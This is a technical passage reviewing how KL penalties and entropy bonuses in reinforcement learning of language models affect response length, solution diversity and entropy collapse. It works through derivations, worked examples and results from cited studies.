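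Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also found early broadening in a much larger run, reported in *Ring-Zero*. They applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, for 3,600 steps in the first stage. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that training first discovers dormant ways of solving problems and then makes the model use them more reliably, but they still regard pretraining as a firm upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The first stage included a KL penalty and an update rule that amplifies unlikely tokens, and either could have preserved rare solutions that a simpler method would have lost.

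Training may broaden a model's abilities more when the model can use tools, because it can combine familiar steps in new ways. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 questions whose second search depended on the result of the first, the starting model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 81. The trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts, whereas it usually shrinks. But the four-question difference comes from five questions gained and one lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Both models solved 84 out of 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of the training.

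Two other studies found that training mostly made models more likely to use abilities they already had. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model that always chose its most probable token got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved each of them at least once in 64 random samples. On average, 23.5% of its samples were correct, so most of these solutions were not rare before training.

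*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts and found that trained models clearly outperformed the starting model at up to 64 samples, but that the lead shrank as the number of samples approached 256. The paper concludes that training raised the probability of correct answers that were unlikely under the starting model. Rare answers can therefore survive training if they are sampled often enough to be reinforced.

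*Primitives and Paths* (2026) cautions that pass@k is also an imperfect measure of what a model can work out. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. A starting model that spreads its guesses widely can therefore look more capable than it is, and can seem to lose an ability when training makes it stop guessing.

Solutions do not necessarily get shorter when training narrows their range. As Tang and colleagues trained the model, its responses to simple questions it already answered correctly kept getting longer.

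## What the KL penalty does to length and simplicity

In the softmax example, training widened the odds between two equally accurate methods from 5 to 1 to 50 to 1, although the change earned no extra reward. A KL penalty penalizes this change, and in theory a penalty of any strength keeps the odds at 5 to 1. But the usual penalties are probably too weak to do this in practice, and much of the software that applies them follows a different gradient from the one in the theory.

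### The policy that an ideal penalty leads to

For a single prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the policy's probability of writing the whole response $y$. With the penalty, training maximises

$$F(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. To find the best policy, multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total, $Z$, so that the probabilities sum to one:

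$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$F(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

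With a reward of 1 or 0, the probability of every correct response is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, and that of every wrong one by 1. Rescaling then multiplies all the probabilities by the same constant, so the odds between any two correct responses are the same as in the reference model for any value of $\beta$.

Suppose that the long, familiar method in the earlier example takes 1,000 tokens, the short, rare one takes 200, and wrong answers take 1,500. The best policies are:

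| $\beta$ | Long, familiar method | Short, rare method | Wrong answers | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10.0% | 2.0% | 88.0% | 1,424 |
| 1 | 22.5% | 4.5% | 73.0% | 1,329 |
| 0.5 | 41.8% | 8.4% | 49.8% | 1,182 |
| 0.2 | 79.4% | 15.9% | 4.7% | 896 |
| 0.1 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.03% | 867 |

The odds between the two methods are 5 to 1 in every row. The mean length falls only because wrong answers disappear. If $s$ is the policy's success rate, the mean length is

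$$s\,L_{\text{correct}}+(1-s)\,L_{\text{wrong}}$$

where both $L$s are the reference model's own averages for that prompt. An ideal penalty therefore keeps the mean between two numbers that were fixed before training began. If the wrong answers took 500 tokens instead of 1,500, the mean would rise towards 867.

### Why a weak penalty may not hold the odds

The best policy keeps the odds at 5 to 1 even when $\beta$ is tiny, but the advantage of reaching it shrinks with $\beta$. Dropping the rare method raises the KL divergence by 0.18, as in the comparison with Shenfeld and colleagues' closest policy. At DeepSeek's $\beta=0.001$, that adds a penalty of 0.00018, on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Sampling noise could easily hide this difference, and the softmax updates would keep shifting probability towards the familiar method until the penalty offset them. At $\beta=0.1$ the added penalty is 0.018,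 which is still small.

A weak penalty also makes the best policy very sensitive to small differences in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the odds between two responses change by a factor of $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. If the reward is the share of tests passed and $\beta=0.001$, the odds of a program that passes all of 100 tests over one that passes 99 rise by a factor of about 22,000.

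They also object that, when rewards are equal, a correct solution that is rare in the reference model stays rare relative to the common ones, even if $\beta$ is lowered. Their remedy is to give rare correct responses a higher reward. To become as likely as a more common correct response, a rare one needs an extra reward of $\beta$ times the logarithm of the common response's reference probability divided by its own. In the example above with $\beta=0.1$, the rare method would need an extra $0.1\times\ln5\approx0.16$.

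Such a rule would affect length if it compared whole strings. If each token has an average probability of 0.9, the log-probability of a 1,000-token response is about 95 lower than that of a 100-token one. At $\beta=0.001$, the longer response would receive about 0.095 more reward for that reason alone, even if it used the more common method.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another change to the reward, dividing it by the policy's probability of the outcome. The paper argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this push and needs careful tuning. In the softmax example, though, both methods earned the same expected reward, and the drift came from how the updates changed the probabilities.

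### When the model can choose only a method

The result about fixed odds assumes that the model can raise the probability of each correct response individually. On a new problem, the model often can't predict which attempts will succeed, so it can only select a method, and its expected accuracy is that method's average accuracy.

The model in the earlier example uses a four-step solution 10% of the time, with 80% accuracy, and a ten-step one 90% of the time, with 60% accuracy. If it could pick out the correct responses, a weak penalty would lead it to use four steps in about 13% of its answers, because correct four-step solutions make up $0.08/(0.08+0.54)$ of the reference model's correct responses. If it can choose only the method, each method's average accuracy replaces the reward in the exponent, and the odds shift towards four steps by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ the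 model uses four steps 45% of the time, and with $\beta=0.01$ it almost always does. A weak penalty therefore allows the convergence on the most accurate length that Wu and colleagues proved without a penalty.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a qualitative prediction about a more extreme case. If the model can't represent the ideal policy, training should concentrate on fewer and fewer valid outputs as $\beta$ shrinks. This is because a small $\beta$ makes any gain in the share of valid outputs outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a language model can easily learn to write one valid output with near certainty.

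The same limitation explains what a KL penalty does in Bu and colleagues' tree of statements, where the model knows the type of question but not its numbers. The best policy there multiplies each next statement's reference probability by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the statement's advantage. Statements on easy chains have higher advantages, so the odds still shift toward easy chains despite the penalty. A larger $\beta$ makes the shift smaller.

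Bu and colleagues prove that a large enough $\beta$ keeps the success rate on questions that only hard chains can solve above a chosen level $\epsilon'$, provided $\epsilon'$ is less than one divided by the number of chains from the question's starting point. The required $\beta$ is at least of the order of $ML/\log(1/\epsilon')$, where $M$ is the number of likely successors and $L$ the number of layers. With $M=10$, $L=6$ and $\epsilon'=0.01$, that is about 13, ignoring an unknown constant factor. Training runs on language models typically use values thousands of times smaller, so the theorem gives little assurance that they will maintain this success rate.

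In the simulation, GRPO with a KL penalty gave these results. The accuracies follow from the share of questions each chain solves, and the range comes from differences in accuracy among the hard chains.

| Training | Easy chains | Hard chains | Invalid chains | Implied accuracy | Valid chains on a second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 16–17% | 21.1% |
| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | about 69% | 2.4% |
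| GRPO with KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% | 34–36% | 55.9% |

The penalty kept the ratio of easy to hard chains at 2.9, close to the starting model's 2.7, while REINFORCE raised it to 27.5. But with the penalty, more than a third of all chains were still invalid, and accuracy was about half of what REINFORCE achieved. A weaker penalty would remove more invalid chains but would also shift the balance towards easy chains, which solve more questions. All the chains have the same number of statements, so none of this affects length.

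In the last column, the share of valid chains on the second task, which the model didn't train on, more than doubled. Staying close to the starting model would have left it near 21%. Bu and colleagues attribute the increase to unlikely transitions that the two tasks share.

### How the cost depends on length

The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses is a sum over tokens. As Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write it,

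$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If the policy has moved away from the reference model by about the same amount at every token, the KL penalty on a 10,000-token response is about 100 times the penalty on a 100-token response. If the policy hasn't moved, the penalty is zero regardless of length.

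Splitting the penalty into two parts makes this clearer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. The second part favours short responses, because a string's log-probability falls with every token. The first part offsets it, because longer responses can vary in more ways. In an unchanged model the two cancel exactly.

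When the policy collapses onto one string, its entropy is zero and no longer offsets the cross-entropy term, so the KL penalty is $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. If the reference model gives each token an average probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 10.5 for a string of 100 tokens and 105 for one of 1,000. With $\beta=0.001$, these reduce the reward by about 0.01 and 0.1. So if training concentrates on a single output, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* predicts, a penalty summed over tokens favours a short one.

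A large change in response length can produce only a small KL divergence. Suppose that, after its first answer, the reference model stops 30% of the time and otherwise starts a second check that doubles the length of the response. The KL divergence is $\ln(1/0.3)\approx1.2$ for a policy that always stops and $\ln(1/0.7)\approx0.36$ for one that always checks. At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty subtracts 0.0012 and 0.0004 from the reward, so it hardly discourages either change. It is larger for the shortening in this example because the reference model usually checks.

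*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar argument about what a model changes first when it is trained without answer labels and a response earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of samples. Changing every reasoning step adds to the KL penalty at every step, while changing only the final answer adds to it at a few tokens. The model can therefore agree with the majority at the smallest penalty by keeping its reasoning and changing the answer.

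That argument uses the sum of the penalty over tokens. GRPO's formula divides this sum by the response length, so a policy that has moved equally far from the reference model at every token gets the same average penalty in a long response as in a short one. GRPO also divides the reward term by length, so the penalty and the reward term keep the same relative weight within each response. When all the advantages are zero, though, only the averaged penalty remains.

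### The gradient that the software follows

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so training estimates the penalty from the sampled ones. Three estimators are common. Let $q_t$ be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's:

$$k_1=-\log q_t,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log q_t)^2,\qquad k_3=q_t-1-\log q_t$$

On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ give the correct KL divergence, while $k_2$ gives an approximation. GRPO's penalty is $k_3$, which varies less than $k_1$.

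A correct estimate of the penalty can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the parameters changes the penalty on a given response and also changes which responses the policy writes. For a total penalty $K$ on a response, the gradient has a part for each:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[K]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla K]+\mathbb{E}\big[K\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

Software follows only the first part if it adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates it, and only the second if it subtracts the penalty from the reward.

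For $k_1$, the first part is zero on average because the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is zero. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward therefore gives the exact gradient, while adding it to the loss gives only noise. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, this noise made the policy drift away from the reference model even though the penalty was the only term in the loss.

For $k_3$ in the loss, which is GRPO's choice, the gradient pulls the policy towards the reference model but belongs to the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. Tang and Munos show that for a single choice this leads to a different policy:

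$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Correct responses again share a common factor, so the odds between them don't change. But the probability of wrong responses declines more slowly as $\beta$ falls. In the example with three responses, their probability is 8.7% at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 0.03% under the correct penalty.

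For a sequence of tokens, even this result no longer holds. Each term in the loss compares the two models at one position and leaves out how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. Tang and Munos show that the resulting update isn't the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. GRPO's loss omits the second part of the gradient, which is the only part that lowers the probability of a whole response in proportion to its total penalty. Only that part can therefore favour a short response for having a smaller total.

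Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both estimators in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1:

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | exact gradient, stable training | zero on average, often unstable |
| $k_3$ | biased gradient, training collapsed | biased gradient, stable training |

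The version with $k_1$ in the reward scored higher than the other stable version. At $\beta=0.05$, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training data. For Llama, it averaged 16% and 4%. In both versions, a smaller $\beta$ gave higher accuracy on the MATH test problems. The 1,024-token limit on responses left little room for length to change.

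Developers have begun to correct GRPO's KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. The ratio depends on the parameters, so differentiating it restores the missing effect on which token the policy chooses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another correction, which keeps the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$. When applied token by token, both corrections still omit each token's effect on later penalties, so neither would penalize a response for being long.

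### The collapse on unsolvable problems

A KL penalty seems to have shortened responses by itself in one experiment. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four unsolvable problems, where only the KL term was left, and the model quickly converged to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. Their figure plots the minimum response length, so some responses may have stayed longer. They suggest that shorter responses probably incur a lower KL penalty.

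This explanation cannot account for what first moved the model away from the reference model. The two started out identical, so the penalty was zero at every length, and shortening responses could only raise it. With $k_3$ in the loss, the penalty's gradient at the start is also exactly zero for every sampled token, because it is proportional to $1-q_t$.

Rounding error is one possible cause of the initial drift. The Adam optimiser, which most projects use, divides each gradient by its recent size, so it can turn even very small errors into full-sized steps when the true gradient is zero. Once the model has drifted, it becomes more plausible that the penalty shortens responses. Suppose the model's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.01 per token. A 10,000-token response then has a total penalty of 100. If the reference model would finish within 80 tokens once in a million attempts,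 a policy that always did so would have a penalty of about 14 for that change and 0.8 for the drift. Stopping early therefore gives a lower penalty than writing the long response with the drift, though returning to the reference model would lower it further.

This comparison uses the summed penalty. GRPO's standard loss averages the penalty over tokens and ignores later penalties, so its gradient doesn't reward stopping early to avoid them. If Fatemi and colleagues used the standard loss, their explanation is probably wrong. Using $k_1$ in the loss wouldn't explain the collapse either. It lowers the probability of every sampled response, and dividing by length strengthens this effect for short responses, so responses should get longer.

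The $k_3$ estimator may still explain why the model didn't recover. Suppose the policy now continues past a certain point only once in 10,000 attempts, while the reference model does so 99% of the time. If the policy sampled the token that continues the response, the penalty would push that token's probability up very strongly, with a weight of about 9,900. But with eight responses to each of four problems, the policy would sample it only about once in 300 batches. In most batches, the penalty would do almost nothing to restore the longer responses.

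The KL term also dominated the loss in Fatemi and colleagues' GRPO run on eight MATH problems once the model solved them all, but they report no collapse to very short outputs. The reward may explain the difference. If the model had started giving short wrong answers to these solvable problems, the advantages would have become nonzero again and corrected it, whereas nothing would correct the same drift on unsolvable problems.

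Plotting the KL divergence alongside response length would test their explanation. If the penalty caused the shortening, the total divergence should fall as responses shrink. Repeating the run with $\beta=0$ would also test it, because with no penalty and no advantages the loss has no gradient.

### Training with little or no penalty

Many projects avoid the problem by leaving the penalty out. DAPO and Dr. GRPO do so, as does *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *iGRPO* (2026) compared several small values of $\beta$ and found little difference in accuracy. A value of 0.0001 scored best, but the project used 0 because the training was simpler.

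Few comparisons vary $\beta$ and report response length. One is in *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which trained Qwen2.5 models to reason before translating. Without the KL penalty, responses first shortened and then tended to grow, within a limit of 1,024 tokens. The penalty restricted length but not the gains in translation quality. Much of the improvement came in the first 400 steps, before responses had grown substantially.

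Responses can still grow under a weak penalty, however. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), responses lengthened during GRPO training of Phi-4-reasoning-plus with $\beta=0.001$. Responses can also shrink without a penalty, as in *JustRL*, where they fell to around half their starting length.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared two training runs of Qwen3-1.7B-Base without a KL penalty. In the first, they collected responses to 512 problems at a time and updated the model on 32 problems at a time. Responses shortened, and accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks fell. In the second, they collected responses to 64 problems at a time and updated the model on all 64 together. Responses kept growing, and accuracy was steady. The model in the first run changed many times before it generated new responses,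 so it was learning from increasingly outdated ones. They also measured a growing gap between the token probabilities computed by the sampling software and by the training software.

A KL penalty might have prevented that decline. When Shah and colleagues trained on responses from older versions of the policy, both stable forms of the penalty steadied runs that were unstable without one. A coefficient of $\beta=0.005$ was enough for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the Countdown number game. Nobody has yet shown that a penalty would also have kept Nohara and colleagues' responses from shortening.

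Strong penalties can preserve a range of solutions, but the cost depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) added a KL penalty to Dr. GRPO for a model with half a billion parameters and tried values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3. The comparison was with replay, a method that keeps training on correct solutions found earlier. At $\beta=0.3$, the results on two of the tasks were:

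| Task | Method | Diversity score | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the starting model already had a diversity score of 0.91, so staying close to it preserved many solutions. On MathIR, the same penalty prevented most of the learning. This may be because, under the formula for the best policy, the odds of a correct response can rise by a factor of at most $e^{1/0.3}\approx28$ at $\beta=0.3$. An increase that large would raise the starting model's success rate on a problem from 50% to 97%, but from 0.1% to only 2.7%.

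Replacing the reference model during training relaxes this limit. If each round of training reaches its best policy and that policy becomes the next reference, the factor for correct responses after $n$ rounds is $e^{n/\beta}$, the same as for one round with a penalty of $\beta/n$. DeepSeek-AI replaced its reference model every 400 steps. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang et al. (2026) combine regular replacement with a corrected KL gradient and modified clipping, and report scores up to six percentage points higher than DAPO's on AIME problems.

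In theory, replacing the reference model leaves the odds between correct responses unchanged, because each round preserves them. In practice, the new reference model inherits any earlier drift. If responses have halved in length by then, the penalty now penalizes a return to their original length instead of encouraging it.

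## What the entropy bonus does to length and simplicity

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more options. Unlike a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a particular model, it uses no reference model. Developers add the bonus because without it, a model's token choices tend to become almost certain early in training.

### Why token choices become nearly certain

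Researchers call this entropy collapse. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

They also derived how a single update changes entropy when the policy chooses among a few options:

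$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p_i,\ p_iA_i\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the covariance is over options drawn from the policy. Reinforcing a likely option lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. The earlier softmax example with two correct methods shows both effects. Its entropy rises from 0.42 to 0.80 over the first two updates, as the correct methods gain on the wrong answers, then falls to 0.25 by the fourth, when the familiar method dominates. In Cui and colleagues' measurements, the covariance stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise attributes the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages.

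Without entropy control, a simple curve fitted the relation between validation accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

$$R=b-a\,e^{H}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Accuracy cannot exceed $b-a$, its value when entropy reaches zero, and Cui and colleagues conclude that models gain accuracy by losing entropy. The curve doesn't show that preserving entropy would raise this maximum. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several algorithms and found that accuracy did not track entropy. One of them, GTPO, reduced entropy to near zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH500.

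Entropy collapses faster when training reuses its data more often. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared one, two and four updates per batch of responses. With one update, entropy declined gradually. With two or four, it collapsed early and test accuracy was worse. Nohara and colleagues' run with shrinking responses made 16 updates per batch, so entropy collapse may have contributed to its decline. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, only postpones the collapse, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

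A collapsed policy can still write long responses, because repetitive text is easy to predict even when it is long. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models to write code using rewards computed from the model's own outputs, including token-level entropy. Some runs ended with responses of under 1,400 tokens, but another ended with degenerate text of about 8,174 tokens and an entropy of only about 0.007.

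### What a bonus would do to the five arithmetic lengths

Wu and colleagues' small arithmetic model could choose among five solution lengths, and training moved it towards the most accurate, five steps. Suppose the objective also included the entropy of this choice, with a weight $h$:

$$F(\pi)=\sum_i\pi_iA(N_i)+h\,H(\pi)$$

The best policy then gives each length a probability proportional to $e^{A(N_i)/h}$. The accuracies that Wu and colleagues measured lead to these results:

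| Bonus weight $h$ | 5 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps | Mean length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 96.0% |
| 0.005 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.2 | 95.9% |
| 0.02 | 49.9% | 30.3% | 18.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 6.0 | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 30.5% | 27.6% | 25.0% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.4 | 93.6% |
| Very large | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 11.0 | 88.4% |

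At $h=0.1$, solutions are almost 50% longer than they would be without a bonus, and accuracy is 2.4 percentage points lower. This is a bias in the strict sense, but it lengthens solutions here only because the most accurate length is also the shortest. If the most accurate length had been 24 steps, the same bonus would have shortened solutions.

A KL penalty towards a uniform reference gives exactly the same result. For five options, the divergence from the uniform distribution $u$ is

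$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,u)=\ln5-H(\pi)$$

so penalising the divergence and rewarding the entropy are the same thing. Wu and colleagues' model had learned from an equal mix of the five lengths, so a KL penalty towards that starting model would have had nearly the same effect as a bonus.

A practical language model starts out favoring some responses over others. In the softmax example, an ideal KL penalty keeps the odds between the familiar and the rare method at 5 to 1, while an entropy bonus on the choice of method would move them to 1 to 1. The bonus would counteract the bias toward solutions that were already likely. It would also reduce the average length of correct responses from 867 tokens to 600, because the rare method takes 200 tokens and the familiar one takes 1,000.

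The difference between a KL penalty and an entropy bonus is larger for tokens. The penalty pulls the model towards the fluent text that the reference model writes, whereas the bonus pulls it towards giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a uniform policy would draw the end token about once in 150,000 draws. Its responses would be noise and would nearly always run to the token limit.

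### Entropy per token and entropy per response

The entropy of the whole response is the expected sum of the entropies of its token choices:

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t\Big]$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the choice at position $t$. A longer response usually has a larger sum, so a bonus on the sum can favour length.

Suppose each step in the arithmetic example can be worded in several ways, which adds 0.5 to the entropy per step without affecting accuracy. A bonus on the entropy summed over steps then multiplies the probability of an $N$-step solution by a further $e^{0.5N}$ before rescaling. With $h=0.1$, the model would choose 24 steps 97% of the time, and its accuracy would fall to about 69%. With $h=0.005$, the mean length would be 5.4 steps, because differences in accuracy would have much more weight. If the bonus instead averaged the wording entropy over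 the steps, it would add the same amount at every length and so would not favour any length.

Entropy in language models is usually measured as an average. Cui and colleagues, for example, divide the summed entropy by the number of tokens. *ERR+* (2026), which rewards drops in entropy during correct reasoning, warns that a raw sum would encourage models to write longer responses to accumulate more drops.

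The effect of the entropy bonus also depends on whether the software adds it to the loss or to the reward, as with the KL penalty. If the bonus is in the loss and is differentiated, the update makes the model less certain at each position in the sampled response, but it doesn't reinforce a long response for having a large total entropy. Adding the summed entropy to the reward would reinforce long responses in this way.

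Even an averaged bonus in the loss could lengthen responses by affecting the end token. For a token with probability $p$ at a position with entropy $H$, the bonus changes the logit in proportion to $-p(\ln p+H)$. Suppose that, after finishing an answer, the model ends its response 95% of the time and otherwise writes "Wait". The entropy is about 0.20 and the expression for the end token is about −0.14, so the bonus makes stopping less likely. In the middle of a sentence, the end token might have a probability of one in a million and the entropy might be 0.5. The bonus would then raise the end token's logit, but the effect would be about 10,000 times weaker. In this example, the bonus therefore mostly delays stopping, unless the extra text lowers the reward enough to offset it.

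These effects on length follow from the formulas and have not come from an experiment with a positive bonus. The closest test reverses the sign. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, used the negative of the summed token entropy as the entire reward, with no reward for correct answers. They trained four models with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The table compares each model before training and at its highest accuracy on AIME 2024:

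| Model | Mean tokens | Accuracy | Truncated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4,077 → 3,511 | 1.7% → 21.7% | 97.1% → 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,092 → 3,344 | 1.3% → 34.2% | 98.3% → 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3,931 → 3,903 | 13.8% → 15.8% | 84.2% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2,177 → 1,910 | 5.0% → 7.1% | 37.5% → 30.0% |

All four models wrote shorter responses, as the derivation predicts. But choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy probably exaggerates the effect, because under a tight length limit a model scores better when more of its responses finish. With further training, accuracy collapsed. A model can also lower its summed entropy by becoming more certain of each token, which may be why a direct length penalty shortened responses more in three of the four models.

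High entropy also doesn't guarantee a variety of methods. In the softmax example, returning the odds between the two methods from 50:1 to 1:1 adds about 0.6 to the entropy of the whole response. If a 1,000-token response contains 100 places where two synonyms are equally likely, those choices contribute about 69. A model can therefore get most of an entropy bonus by varying its wording while always using the same method. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) partly addresses this by also using semantic entropy, which measures variety in meaning, to order its training problems.

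### The search for a workable weight

Cui and colleagues tried four weights for the entropy term. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 held it steady, but accuracy was no better than their other baselines. They did not report response length for these runs.

The weight of 0.005 also did well in an early experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, where it prevented collapse and gave higher test accuracy than 0.001. But in a later experiment on a model that had already been through one stage of training, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model broke down at every weight from 0.0005 to 0.01, while at 0.0001 entropy still fell towards zero. The effect also depended on the training data. At a weight of 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of mathematics problems and rose steadily on another. The report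 gives no response lengths for these comparisons, so they can't show whether a bonus lengthens responses before the text breaks down.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, argue that the damage from the entropy bonus accumulates over long responses. If the bonus moves a share $\epsilon$ of the probability at each position to tokens that make no sense there, a response of $T$ tokens avoids all of them with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, that probability is 95% for 512 tokens and 44% for 8,192. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that the misdirected pressure grows with both response length and vocabulary size.

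Huang, Lu and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different token limits. Entropy bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy with limits of 512 tokens on MATH and 32 on the Countdown number game. Every weight they tried reduced accuracy on MATH when the limit was 4,096 or more. On Countdown with a limit of 512, a weight of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 64.1% to almost zero.

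The formula probably overstates the harm from a weak bonus, because a model can often recover from one odd token. At a weight of 0.001 and a limit of 8,192, accuracy on MATH fell only from 57.0% to 56.6%. The experiment varied the limit and reported accuracy, not response length, so it can't separate the bonus's effect on long responses from the other effects of a higher limit.

### More selective ways to preserve entropy

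Huang, Lu and colleagues' alternative applies the bonus only to plausible tokens. At each position, it takes the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability and rewards entropy within that set. If one token has more than 99%, there is no bonus at that position. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.3% on MATH and 67.0% on Countdown, compared with 57.0% and 64.1% for PPO without a bonus. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.8 percentage points on MATH and 2.9 on Countdown. Again, the results don't include response length.

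The Skywork project adjusted the weight during training instead. It set a target entropy of 0.2, raised the weight by 0.005 after each step when entropy was below the target, and lowered it when entropy was above. The bonus applied only while entropy was at or below the target. This worked with one or two updates per batch, but entropy was still unstable with four. According to the report, this may be because a bonus over the whole vocabulary raises the probability of many unintended tokens.

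Another approach changes the clipping. PPO usually limits the probability ratio to 1.2, so a token that starts at 1% can rise to only about 1.2% in the updates on one batch, while a token that starts at 90% can never reach the limit. The limit therefore holds back unlikely tokens most. *DAPO*'s "clip-higher" raises it to 1.28. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, even when rewards are random, clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it.

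Raising the upper limit doesn't always work. In the Skywork project's run with four updates per batch, limits of 1.25 and 1.265 prevented early collapse and improved test accuracy, but at 1.28, entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve. The report doesn't give response lengths for this comparison either.

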